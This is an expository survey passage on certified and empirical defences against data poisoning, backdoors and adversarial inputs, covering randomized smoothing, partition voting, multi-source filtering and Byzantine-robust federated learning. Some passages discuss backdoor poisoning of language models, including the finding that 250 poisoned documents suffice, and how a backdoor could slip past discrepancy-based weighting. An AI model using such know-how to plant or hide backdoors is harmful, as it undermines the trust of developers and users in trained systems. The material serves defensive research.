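In *SoK* (November 2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset. The five most common test attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

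Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. They report results for 16 defences, although they give the number as 15 in their introduction. The table shows some average results for ImageNet when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Without an attack or a defence, the networks had clean accuracies of 58% to 82%.

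| Defence | Approach | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | Select a clean part of the data | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| BadExpert | Detect inputs with a trigger | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Spectral signatures | Remove outliers in the features | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| Trap and Replace | Confine the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Isolate low-loss examples | 0.1% | 0.0% |
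| NAD | Fine-tune with guidance from a second network | 0.1% | 50.0% |

An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so a low attack success rate is worthless in such a network. NAD had been one of the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. PDB, the best defence on MNIST, was one of three that did not finish within the ten-hour limit.

On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift both stopped the attacks and kept the network useful. But its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 12% even without an attack, and in the SAGE experiments it found at most 105 of 500 poisoned images. The ImageNet result covers only three attacks, two from 2017 and one from 2021, because the other two almost never succeeded there even without a defence.

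When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. They used each defence's default settings throughout and acknowledge that this probably made several perform worse than they could. However, defenders who don't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they have no direct way to tell which settings would work better.

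## Proofs that a prediction cannot be changed

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can try to prove that no attack up to a given size would change the prediction. Analysing a large network exactly is usually infeasible, but a majority vote is much easier to analyse, because an attacker who can change only a limited number of votes can't overturn a large enough lead. The votes can come from predictions on noisy copies of one image, to protect against altered inputs, or from models trained on separate parts of the training set, to protect against poisoned data.

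### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ chooses the leading class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that $g$ then gives the same answer for every perturbation whose L2 size is below

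$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The proof works because moving the image by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when $\delta$ is small compared with the noise. Among all classifiers with the same probabilities, a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$ makes the leading class lose votes fastest. Even then, the leading class keeps a share of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a change of size 0.32 can reduce its share from 90% to 74%, and a change of size 0.64 can reduce it to 50%.

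The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to networks of any size and design. Researchers have also adapted the approach to ranking models and policies. The guarantee covers the vote, not $f$ itself. Without more information about $f$, no proof can certify a larger radius. For linear classifiers, the certified radius equals the size of the smallest successful L2 attack. Smoothing the cat classifier described earlier doesn't change its answers, and both values are 0.90.

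The defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If the classifier assigns 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies to the leading class, the certified radius in the example falls from 0.64 to about 0.61 to allow for sampling error. The usual settings allow a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Large radii need many samples. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the largest radius that can be certified with noise of 0.5 is 1.6, and using 100,000 copies raises it only to 1.9. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a graphics processor.

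Classifying an image without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can't change the winner of the ideal vote but can make the vote so close that the sampled version gives no answer.

### Removing the noise before the vote

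Adding more noise can extend the proof to larger changes, but it makes images harder to recognize, so clean accuracy falls. Denoised smoothing reduces this loss by denoising each noisy copy before classifying it. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as $f$. DiffPure also cleans the image before classifying it, using a diffusion model, but it labels only one purified copy, so there is no vote on which to base a proof.

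*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combined an off-the-shelf diffusion model with an off-the-shelf classifier. On ImageNet, it reached 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, up from 49% in 2019. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model often misestimates the noise, leaving errors that make the classifier less accurate. They used gradients to find the noise that most harmed classification after denoising, then fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares ImageNet results at four L2 radii. Clean accuracy varies because different radii need different noise levels.

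| Method | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a denoiser, 2019 | 44–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoising, classifier fine-tuned on random noise | 67–76% | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Denoising, classifier fine-tuned on harmful noise, 2025 | 68–79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 74% is based on only 100 test images, so its 95% interval is about 65% to 82%, and it is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022, though Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier. They compared smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 using the same older network design. Their method certified 62.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at a radius of 1.0. A 2019 method without a denoiser did slightly better at the smaller radius, with 63.4%.

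No single noise level works well at every radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) therefore lets the level depend on the input, and reports strong results at both small and large radii with modest extra computation.

These radii are small for large photographs. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet image, alters each value by about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table, to cover the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255. The certified 74% is therefore not comparable with RobustBench's top ImageNet score of 62.12%, which measures robustness to much larger perturbations.

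### Passing intervals through the layers

A defender can also do without a vote and bound what the network itself could do. Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a range. It starts with a range of 8/255 on either side of each colour value, for example, and works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of $c$, then

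$$\text{outputs lie within } |W|\,r \text{ of } Wc+b,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of each range. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. The whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

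The ranges are often too wide because they ignore how the values depend on one another. Suppose two inputs $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and a small network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

The first term lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so the method subtracts 0.2 from 0.8 and gets a lower bound of 0.6 on the output. But the first term is 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and the second term is then zero. The true minimum is 0.8. If the prediction changes only when the output falls below 0.7, the network is robust but the method can't prove it.

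This looseness builds up over many layers. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this can also limit what the network learns. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* cites a related method that typically left many of a network's filters and weights at exactly zero.

Exact methods track the dependencies by considering whether each ReLU is active. The number of combinations can double with every ReLU, and by 2019 no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 ReLUs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent verifiers mostly solve a simplified version of the problem, which is faster but still too slow for systems that must respond in real time.

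### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Another way to get a certificate is to build the network so that its scores can't change quickly. A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. For L2 perturbations, if the top score leads the next by $m$, the answer can't change within a radius of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

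With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.9, the radius is again 0.64. The certificate requires only one run of the network and has no chance of error from sampling, but the defender has to know $L$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on $L$, but often a very loose one. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the limit is 1,024, and the certified radius in the example shrinks to about 0.0006.

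Researchers design layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances. Networks built from these layers have been hard to scale up, and most had no more than 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with 1 to 2 billion. Ordinary gradient descent would not keep the matrices orthogonal, so their training method rotates the matrices slightly at each step. They also replaced attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the image, because it has no simple Lipschitz bound. Their networks instead shift some of the features sideways, up or down, which mixes information without changing distances. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was up to eight percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

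*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for L2 certificates. Both certify that an answer is stable, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to give the same wrong answer for every nearby image.

### Voting over separately trained models

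Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a vote to protect against poisoned data:

1. Split the training set into $k$ parts that don't overlap.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each test input to all $k$ models and return the class with the most votes.

An inserted example ends up in one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. If that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, the gap shrinks by two. Suppose 50 models give 30 votes to "cat", 15 to "dog" and 5 to other classes. Seven inserted examples can at worst change the result to 23 against 22, and "cat" still wins. An eighth could reverse it. In general, with $n_c$ votes for the winner and $n_{c'}$ for the runner-up, the vote tolerates

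$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - n_{c'}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, or sometimes one fewer, depending on how the method breaks ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, which may fall into a different part. Seven changes therefore cover only three altered examples.

The guarantee also applies to training data that may already be poisoned. If the data differs from the clean version by no more than seven insertions or deletions, training on the clean version would have produced the same prediction. This holds however the attacker chose the examples, and it extends to backdoors as long as the defender counts the votes on the input with the trigger.

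The proof requires that inserting one example changes only the part that receives it. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a part using only the image's content, by summing its pixel values and taking the remainder after division by $k$. They also sort the images within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same images always produce the same model.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from only a small share of the data. The last column of the table shows how many insertions or deletions the vote provably tolerates while classifying half of the test images correctly. The attacker may choose different poison for each image.

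| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

Handwritten digits are so easy to learn that 3,000 weak models, each trained on 20 examples, can produce an accurate majority vote. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 50 models is about 25 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. Nine poisoned images are also far fewer than the 500 used in many of the attacks described above. Using 250 models made the result worse because each learned from only about 200 images.

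If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can first learn general features from all the unlabelled images. With this extra step, 1,000 models tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and reached 89.02% accuracy.

Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model's layers narrower as the number of models grew. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, training 16 models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size model, but classifying the 50,000 test images took 119 seconds instead of 15. Even if all 16 models agree, they can tolerate at most eight images inserted into the training set of 1.28 million.

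Finite Aggregation, introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), gives a somewhat stronger guarantee from the same data. It splits the training set into $kd$ smaller parts and uses each part to train $d$ models. With $k = 50$ and $d = 2$, for example, it trains 100 models, each on two of 100 parts. An inserted example can then affect two models. If one of those already votes for the runner-up, the attacker gains nothing from it, and the gap falls by two votes out of 100, whereas in the original method it could fall by two out of 50. Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, without lowering clean accuracy, but it requires $d$ times as many models.

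### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These modest gains raise the question of how much poison any defence could tolerate. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi propose an answer. Take a particular test input, and let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learning method can usually classify it correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than

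$$\text{a constant} \times \frac{N}{n}$$

inserted or deleted examples. Beyond that number, an attacker who knows how the clean data is distributed can make the answer no better than a random guess.

The argument compares two possible worlds with different correct answers. If their data differs in only a share $\delta$ of examples, a learner needs about $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart. But an attacker who rewrites a share $\delta$ of the training set can make one world's data look exactly like the other's. Poisoning about one example in 1,000 could therefore make it impossible to learn a task that otherwise takes 1,000 examples.

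Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for some simple tasks. In one, the inputs form perfectly separate groups, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to which group. In another, the inputs have nothing in common, and the learner must memorize each answer. They also prove it when each class forms a round Gaussian cloud. The general case remains unproven.

If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence, provided the models use the most data-efficient learning method available. A defender with $N$ training examples who gives each model $n$ of them can train $N/n$ models, and the number of insertions the vote tolerates grows in proportion to $N/n$. The conjecture does not specify the constant of proportionality, so a defence that tolerated five times as much poison on CIFAR-10 might still be consistent with it.

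A defender can therefore improve the vote by finding models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by applying more varied random changes to the training images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting models reached similar accuracy with half as much data, so the defender could use twice as many models. This roughly doubled the amount of poisoned data the vote could tolerate. On traffic signs, the tolerated amount more than tripled.

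For a fixed task, the conjectured limit rises in proportion to the size of the training set. Ordinary training doesn't seem to tolerate more poison as the training set grows. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, however much clean text surrounded them. A partition vote would need about 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text, to guarantee that 250 insertions couldn't change an answer, even if all the models agreed.

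### Bounding the training process itself

Partition voting changes how the defender trains, while newer methods try to certify a single model trained in the usual way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the interval method from the network's layers to its whole training run. The method calculates a range for every weight that contains all the values it could reach under the allowed poisoning, then passes test inputs through the network with these ranges as its weights.

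Suppose each training step averages the gradients of 100 examples, one of which the attacker may replace, and every example's gradient for a certain weight is between $-1$ and $1$. With a step size of 0.1, replacing the example changes the first update by at most $0.1 \times 2/100 = 0.002$, so the weight lies within 0.002 of its clean value. At the next step, the gradients of the clean examples are also uncertain because they depend on that weight. The range usually keeps growing, and after many steps it may be too wide to prove anything.

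The method covers both attackers who slightly alter some examples and those who insert new ones. It can also bound the effect of removing someone's data, which is useful for privacy. Preliminary versions date from 2024.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the growing ranges by writing poisoning, training and testing as one optimization problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker has changed it, and further equations describe every training step and the final model's answers on the test set. A solver then searches for the poisoning that causes the most errors. Any solution it finds is a working attack, so the worst possible damage is at least that large. The solver also calculates an upper limit on the damage, and when the two numbers are equal, they give the exact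 worst case.

So far this works only for tiny problems. All the models had a single linear layer with at most ten inputs, and the training sets contained 80 to 320 examples. On a training set of 100 points in two crescent-shaped classes, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks it still gave a valid limit, but not necessarily an exact one. Earlier methods based on ranges certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments, which the researchers attribute to the small datasets, where each poisoned example has more influence.

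Both methods assume that the attacker knows everything about the training run, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. But the certificate holds only for those weights and that order, so a developer who retrains the model with another random seed needs a new certificate.

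## Learning from several sources of unknown reliability

A partition vote splits one training set so that each poisoned example affects only one part. Data often arrives already divided by source, such as hospital, supplier or annotator. A learning algorithm that is given each example's source can compare the sources, even when their reliability is unknown.

### The limit for a single dataset

If an attacker controls a fixed share of a single dataset, more data eventually stops helping. Suppose a spam filter has to choose between two rules that disagree only about messages with attachments. These make up 20% of the mail, and all of them are harmless. In a training set of 1,000 messages, 200 have attachments, and the attacker relabels 100 of these as spam. The data now supports both rules equally. If attachments had been a sign of spam, an attacker could have produced the same data by relabelling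 the other 100. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 20%. With a million messages, the attacker can relabel 100,000 to the same effect.

Bshouty and colleagues proved in 2002 that this limit is general. If the attacker can choose which examples to alter and alters a share $\alpha$ of them, no learning method can get the error below $2\alpha$ more than half the time, even when a perfect rule exists. Kearns and Li found a limit of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ in 1993 for an attacker who alters each example with probability $\alpha$ but can't choose which ones. For $\alpha = 10\%$, the two limits are 20% and about 11%, and neither depends on the amount of data. Filtering out suspicious examples can therefore reduce the damage in such cases but can't eliminate it.

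### Why separate sources help

Now suppose that ten sources each supply 1,000 messages, that the attacker controls one source, and that one genuine message in nine has an attachment. The nine honest sources together contain about 1,000 messages with attachments, all labelled harmless. The attacker fills the tenth source with 1,000 such messages labelled as spam. The two labels are tied again in the pooled data, but a learner that compares the sources can find the one that disagrees with the other nine.

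Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. They compare two datasets by their discrepancy, the largest difference in error rate that any candidate rule $h$ shows between them:

$$d(S_i,S_j) = \sup_h \big|\mathrm{err}_i(h) - \mathrm{err}_j(h)\big|.$$

Their method keeps a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold, then merges the kept sources and trains as usual. If fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, so a corrupted source that passes can do little harm. Honest sources pass because they all sample the same distribution and become more alike as they grow.

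With $N$ sources of $m$ examples each, of which $k$ are honest and a share $\alpha$ corrupted, the learned rule typically has an error above that of the best rule of at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Both terms vanish as $m$ grows, so learning succeeds where it would fail with a single dataset. For ten sources of 10,000 examples, one of them corrupted, the formula gives 0.0043, compared with 0.01 for an honest source that learns alone. Honest participants can therefore gain by sharing data even when one of the others is malicious. The learner doesn't need to know $\alpha$, and a slightly weaker bound holds if the attacker inspects every dataset before choosing which to corrupt.

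Methods that pool the data first lose this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any such method, there are cases in which the error exceeds $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with a probability of more than 1 in 20. With one corrupted source in ten ($\alpha = 0.1$), this threshold is 1.4%, however much data each source provides.

Adding more sources isn't enough either if a fixed share of them is corrupted. For any method, there are cases in which the error exceeds $\alpha/(8m)$ with the same probability. If each source supplies only ten examples and a tenth of the sources are corrupted, this limit is 0.125%, whether there are a hundred sources or a million. Small honest datasets differ by chance, which makes a corrupted one harder to detect, so each source has to supply more examples. Exactly how much error corruption makes unavoidable is unsettled, because this lower limit shrinks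 as $1/m$ while the guarantee shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$.

Knowing how each source produces its signals can help a learner even when there is no attacker. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) compares a learner who has this knowledge with one who sees only the signals, and gives an upper bound on how much the knowledge helps.

### Weighting sources against a reference set

If the learner has a reference set, more than half of the sources can be bad. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure the discrepancy $d_i$ between each source and the reference set, then choose weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and minimize

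$$\sum_i w_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{m_i}}.$$

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples, because a rule learned from few examples is less reliable. The learner then trains on all the sources, multiplying each one's average loss by its weight.

Take three sources of 1,000 examples with discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6, and let $\lambda = 1$:

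| Weights | Discrepancy term | Sample-size term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.233 | 0.018 | 0.252 |

Dropping the third source is best, because its extra examples would reduce the second term by only 0.004 while adding 0.183 to the first. The source would get weight only if $\lambda$ were above about 25. The learner chooses $\lambda$ by testing values on the reference set.

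To estimate a discrepancy, the learner flips the labels in one of the two datasets and trains a classifier on both. A classifier that does well on this combined set is accurate on one of the original datasets and inaccurate on the other. The learner can also do this through gradients, without seeing a source's data. But if the sources compute their own discrepancies, a dishonest one could report a false value. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using secure hardware to prevent this.

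They tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products, treating each product in turn as the target. The reference set was 100 reviews of the target, and every other product supplied another 100. The weighted method misclassified the sentiment of 28.9% of reviews, compared with 30.1% for training on the reference set alone and 31.2% for pooling all the data. The gain is modest, but these sources differed only in how relevant they were to the target, and nobody had corrupted them.

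In the other experiment, the learner had to tell whether the animal in a photograph had a certain attribute, such as being black. It had a reference set of 500 images and 59 other sources of 500 images each. Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted some of these sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling labels or blurring images. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the reference set alone in 442 of 510 combinations of attribute and corruption, and clearly beat training on the pooled data in 468. It was never clearly worse than either.

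None of these corruptions was designed to evade the method. A backdoor could probably evade it, because discrepancy measures average error. If an attacker replaces ten of a source's 1,000 examples, no rule's error rate on that source can change by more than one percentage point. The source would therefore keep nearly all its weight, but ten poisoned examples from each of several sources might be enough to plant a backdoor.

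### FLEA: filtering for fairness as well

A corrupted source can also make a classifier unfair without making it much less accurate. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, use demographic parity as their measure of fairness, which requires a classifier to give positive decisions, such as approving a loan, at the same rate in two groups. FLEA compares every pair of sources and adds up three numbers:

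- The discrepancy, as before.
- The disparity, which is the largest difference between the two sources in how unfair any candidate rule appears.
- The disbalance, which is the difference in the two groups' shares of the data.

FLEA needs no reference set, but more than half of the sources must be clean. Suppose three of five sources are clean and differ from one another by 0.1, while two corrupted sources are identical to each other and differ from the clean ones by 0.5. For each source, FLEA takes the third-smallest distance, counting the zero distance to itself. This is 0.1 for the clean sources. It is 0.5 for the corrupted ones because there are only two of them, so the third-smallest distance is to a clean source. FLEA then keeps the three sources with the lowest values, which are the clean ones.

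Iofinova and colleagues corrupted two of five sources and reported the worst result over eleven scenarios. On a dataset of adult incomes, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive decisions was 22.4 percentage points without filtering, 2.1 with FLEA, and 1.8 when the clean sources were identified in advance. The filter of Konstantinov and colleagues left the gap at 22.4 points. Its thresholds, taken from the theorem, are so strict that it rarely removes anything from datasets of ordinary size.

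FLEA also worked when the honest sources differed somewhat. With census data from 51 US regions, it kept the gap below one percentage point when 20 sources were corrupted. With 25 corrupted, the gap rose to 5.8 points, compared with 26.1 without filtering. The attacks were not tailored to FLEA. Its theorem covers any attack, but only if the sources are large enough. FLEA must train two classifiers for every pair of sources, 2,550 in total for the census data, which would be slow with thousands of sources.

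### When most of the data is bad

Without a reference set, a learner can't find a single right answer if most of the data is bad. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) gives a simple example in which only 20% of the points are genuine. An attacker can arrange the rest so that the data forms five equal, widely separated clusters, any of which could be the genuine one.

The learner could still give five answers and guarantee that one of them is nearly right, an approach called list-decodable learning. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that this is possible for a wide range of problems. When a share $\alpha$ of the points is genuine, and those points have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, its method produces a short list of estimates of the mean, one of which has an error of at most about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$,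 up to logarithmic factors. A bad point either resembles the genuine ones and does little harm, or differs so much that it ends up in another cluster.

They also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the learner has a few trusted points as well. To pick the right answer from a list of $m$ candidates, the learner needs only on the order of $\log m$ trusted points. Conversely, a method that needs trusted points can be used to produce a list of candidates. If three trusted points would be enough to solve a problem and 20% of the data is genuine, a random triple has a 1 in 125 chance of being entirely genuine. The learner can therefore draw a few hundred triples, treat each as trusted, and list the resulting answers.

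*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in semi-verified learning typically depends on $\alpha$ and doesn't shrink as the number of clean samples grows. In November 2025, Chen, Compton and colleagues, in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed how to make the error as small as desired by using a longer list. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, a list of

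$$L = \exp\!\Big(O\big(\tfrac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\big)\Big)$$

candidates is enough for one of them to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean. They also proved that no method can do it with a substantially smaller exponent. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and about $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points are enough to choose from the list.

The formula leaves a constant factor in the exponent unspecified. If that factor were 1, a learner with 25% genuine data who wanted an error of 0.5 would need a list of about 2,200 candidates and about 30 trusted points. In 1,000 dimensions, averaging trusted points alone would take 4,000 of them to reach the same error. For an error of 0.01, the list would have about $e^{19{,}200}$ candidates, so high accuracy would be impractical even though the algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$.

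A learner may also not need an honest majority if the bad sources teach different unwanted behaviours. *Defense via Consensus* (2026), on adapting language models with data from several suppliers, assumes only that more sources teach the desired skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Five useful sources out of twelve could meet this condition if no more than four promote the same product or plant the same backdoor.

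### Unreliable raters and noisy labels

When many people each judge a few items, a learner can in theory recover nearly all the correct answers even if very few of the people are reliable. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) consider raters who each give yes-or-no answers about $r$ random items. If the good raters never make mistakes, this recovery is possible as long as more than one rater in $2^r$ is good. The learner also needs the true answers for some items, but the number needed doesn't grow with the total. If each rater judges ten items, slightly more than one in 1,024 raters must be good. At exactly one in 1,024, the bad raters can make all 1,024 patterns of answers equally common, so the data contains no information.

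However, the number of raters must be larger than the number of items raised to the power $r$. For 1,000 items and ten answers per rater, this requires more than $10^{30}$ raters. With two answers each, about a million raters might be enough, but more than a quarter of them would have to be good.

Most work on noisy labels assumes that annotators are careless rather than hostile. A classic method estimates each annotator's error rates without knowing any correct labels. It starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, measures how often each annotator disagrees with it, gives the more reliable annotators more influence, and repeats. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60%. If the first says "cat" and the others say "dog", the odds in favour of "cat" are

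$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \Big(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\Big)^2 \approx 8.4,$$

or a probability of 89%, provided that the two labels were equally likely beforehand and the annotators err independently. Annotators who collude violate the last condition and can make each other look reliable.

Methods for training language models on labels from annotators of unknown reliability usually clean the labels before fine-tuning. *REALM* (2026) instead learns each annotator's reliability during fine-tuning, without a clean reference set.

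When nobody knows who supplied each label, the learner has to rely on the examples themselves. Deep networks can memorize wrong labels, so researchers have tried loss functions that are less sensitive to them. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) first trains the network on the images without labels, so that it learns useful features before it can memorize mistakes. Other methods treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled, because networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. In a backdoor attack, these methods could accept the poisoned examples if, as anti-backdoor learning assumes, those examples have the lowest loss.

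### Combining updates from many participants

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a server, which averages them. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether because of an attack or a malfunction. A single one can ruin an average. If four participants propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and a fifth sends −100, the average is about −19. Servers can use more robust rules instead:

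- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, here 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, which also gives 1.0 here.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Krum picks the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.
- Centred clipping limits how far any one update can pull the result away from a reference point.

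A robust aggregation rule isn't enough by itself. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that attackers can hide small changes within the normal variation of honest updates, and these can add up over many rounds. Participants can make this harder by sending a running average of their gradients, called momentum, which reduces random noise and makes malicious updates stand out more.

Distance-based rules can also miss attacks on fairness. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attacker can make the model unfair while keeping it accurate and keeping their update close to the honest ones. FLEA's disparity measure targets the same problem, but FLEA needs access to the data.

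### Honest participants who differ

All these methods have difficulty telling a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data. Suppose 20 participants each send one number, and eleven send 0 while nine send 1. A rule that claims to withstand nine attackers must answer 0, because the eleven might be the only honest participants. But if everyone is honest, the right average is 0.45, and the rule has ignored nearly half of them. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses this argument to prove a lower limit on the error of any robust rule. For a rule that withstands $\hat f$ attackers when only $f$ of the $n$ participants are malicious, the squared error can be at least

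$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With 20 honest participants, the ratio is 0.82 for a rule that guards against nine attackers and 0.11 for one that guards against two. Guarding against more attackers than there are therefore has a price, and it falls on the honest minority. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) adds that robustness is impossible without some limit on how much honest participants' data can differ.

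Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this drawback on three medical datasets divided among real hospitals or regions. One had skin images from six centres, the largest of which held 53.4% of the training images. With no attacker, plain averaging reached a balanced accuracy, which weights every diagnosis equally, of 49.6%. Centred clipping reached 49.4%, the median 44.3% and Krum 23.2%. The median gave the largest centre about half of an equal share of influence, because that centre's updates were unusual. On the heart-disease data, the robust rules instead discounted the smallest hospital, which had 30 patients in the training set.

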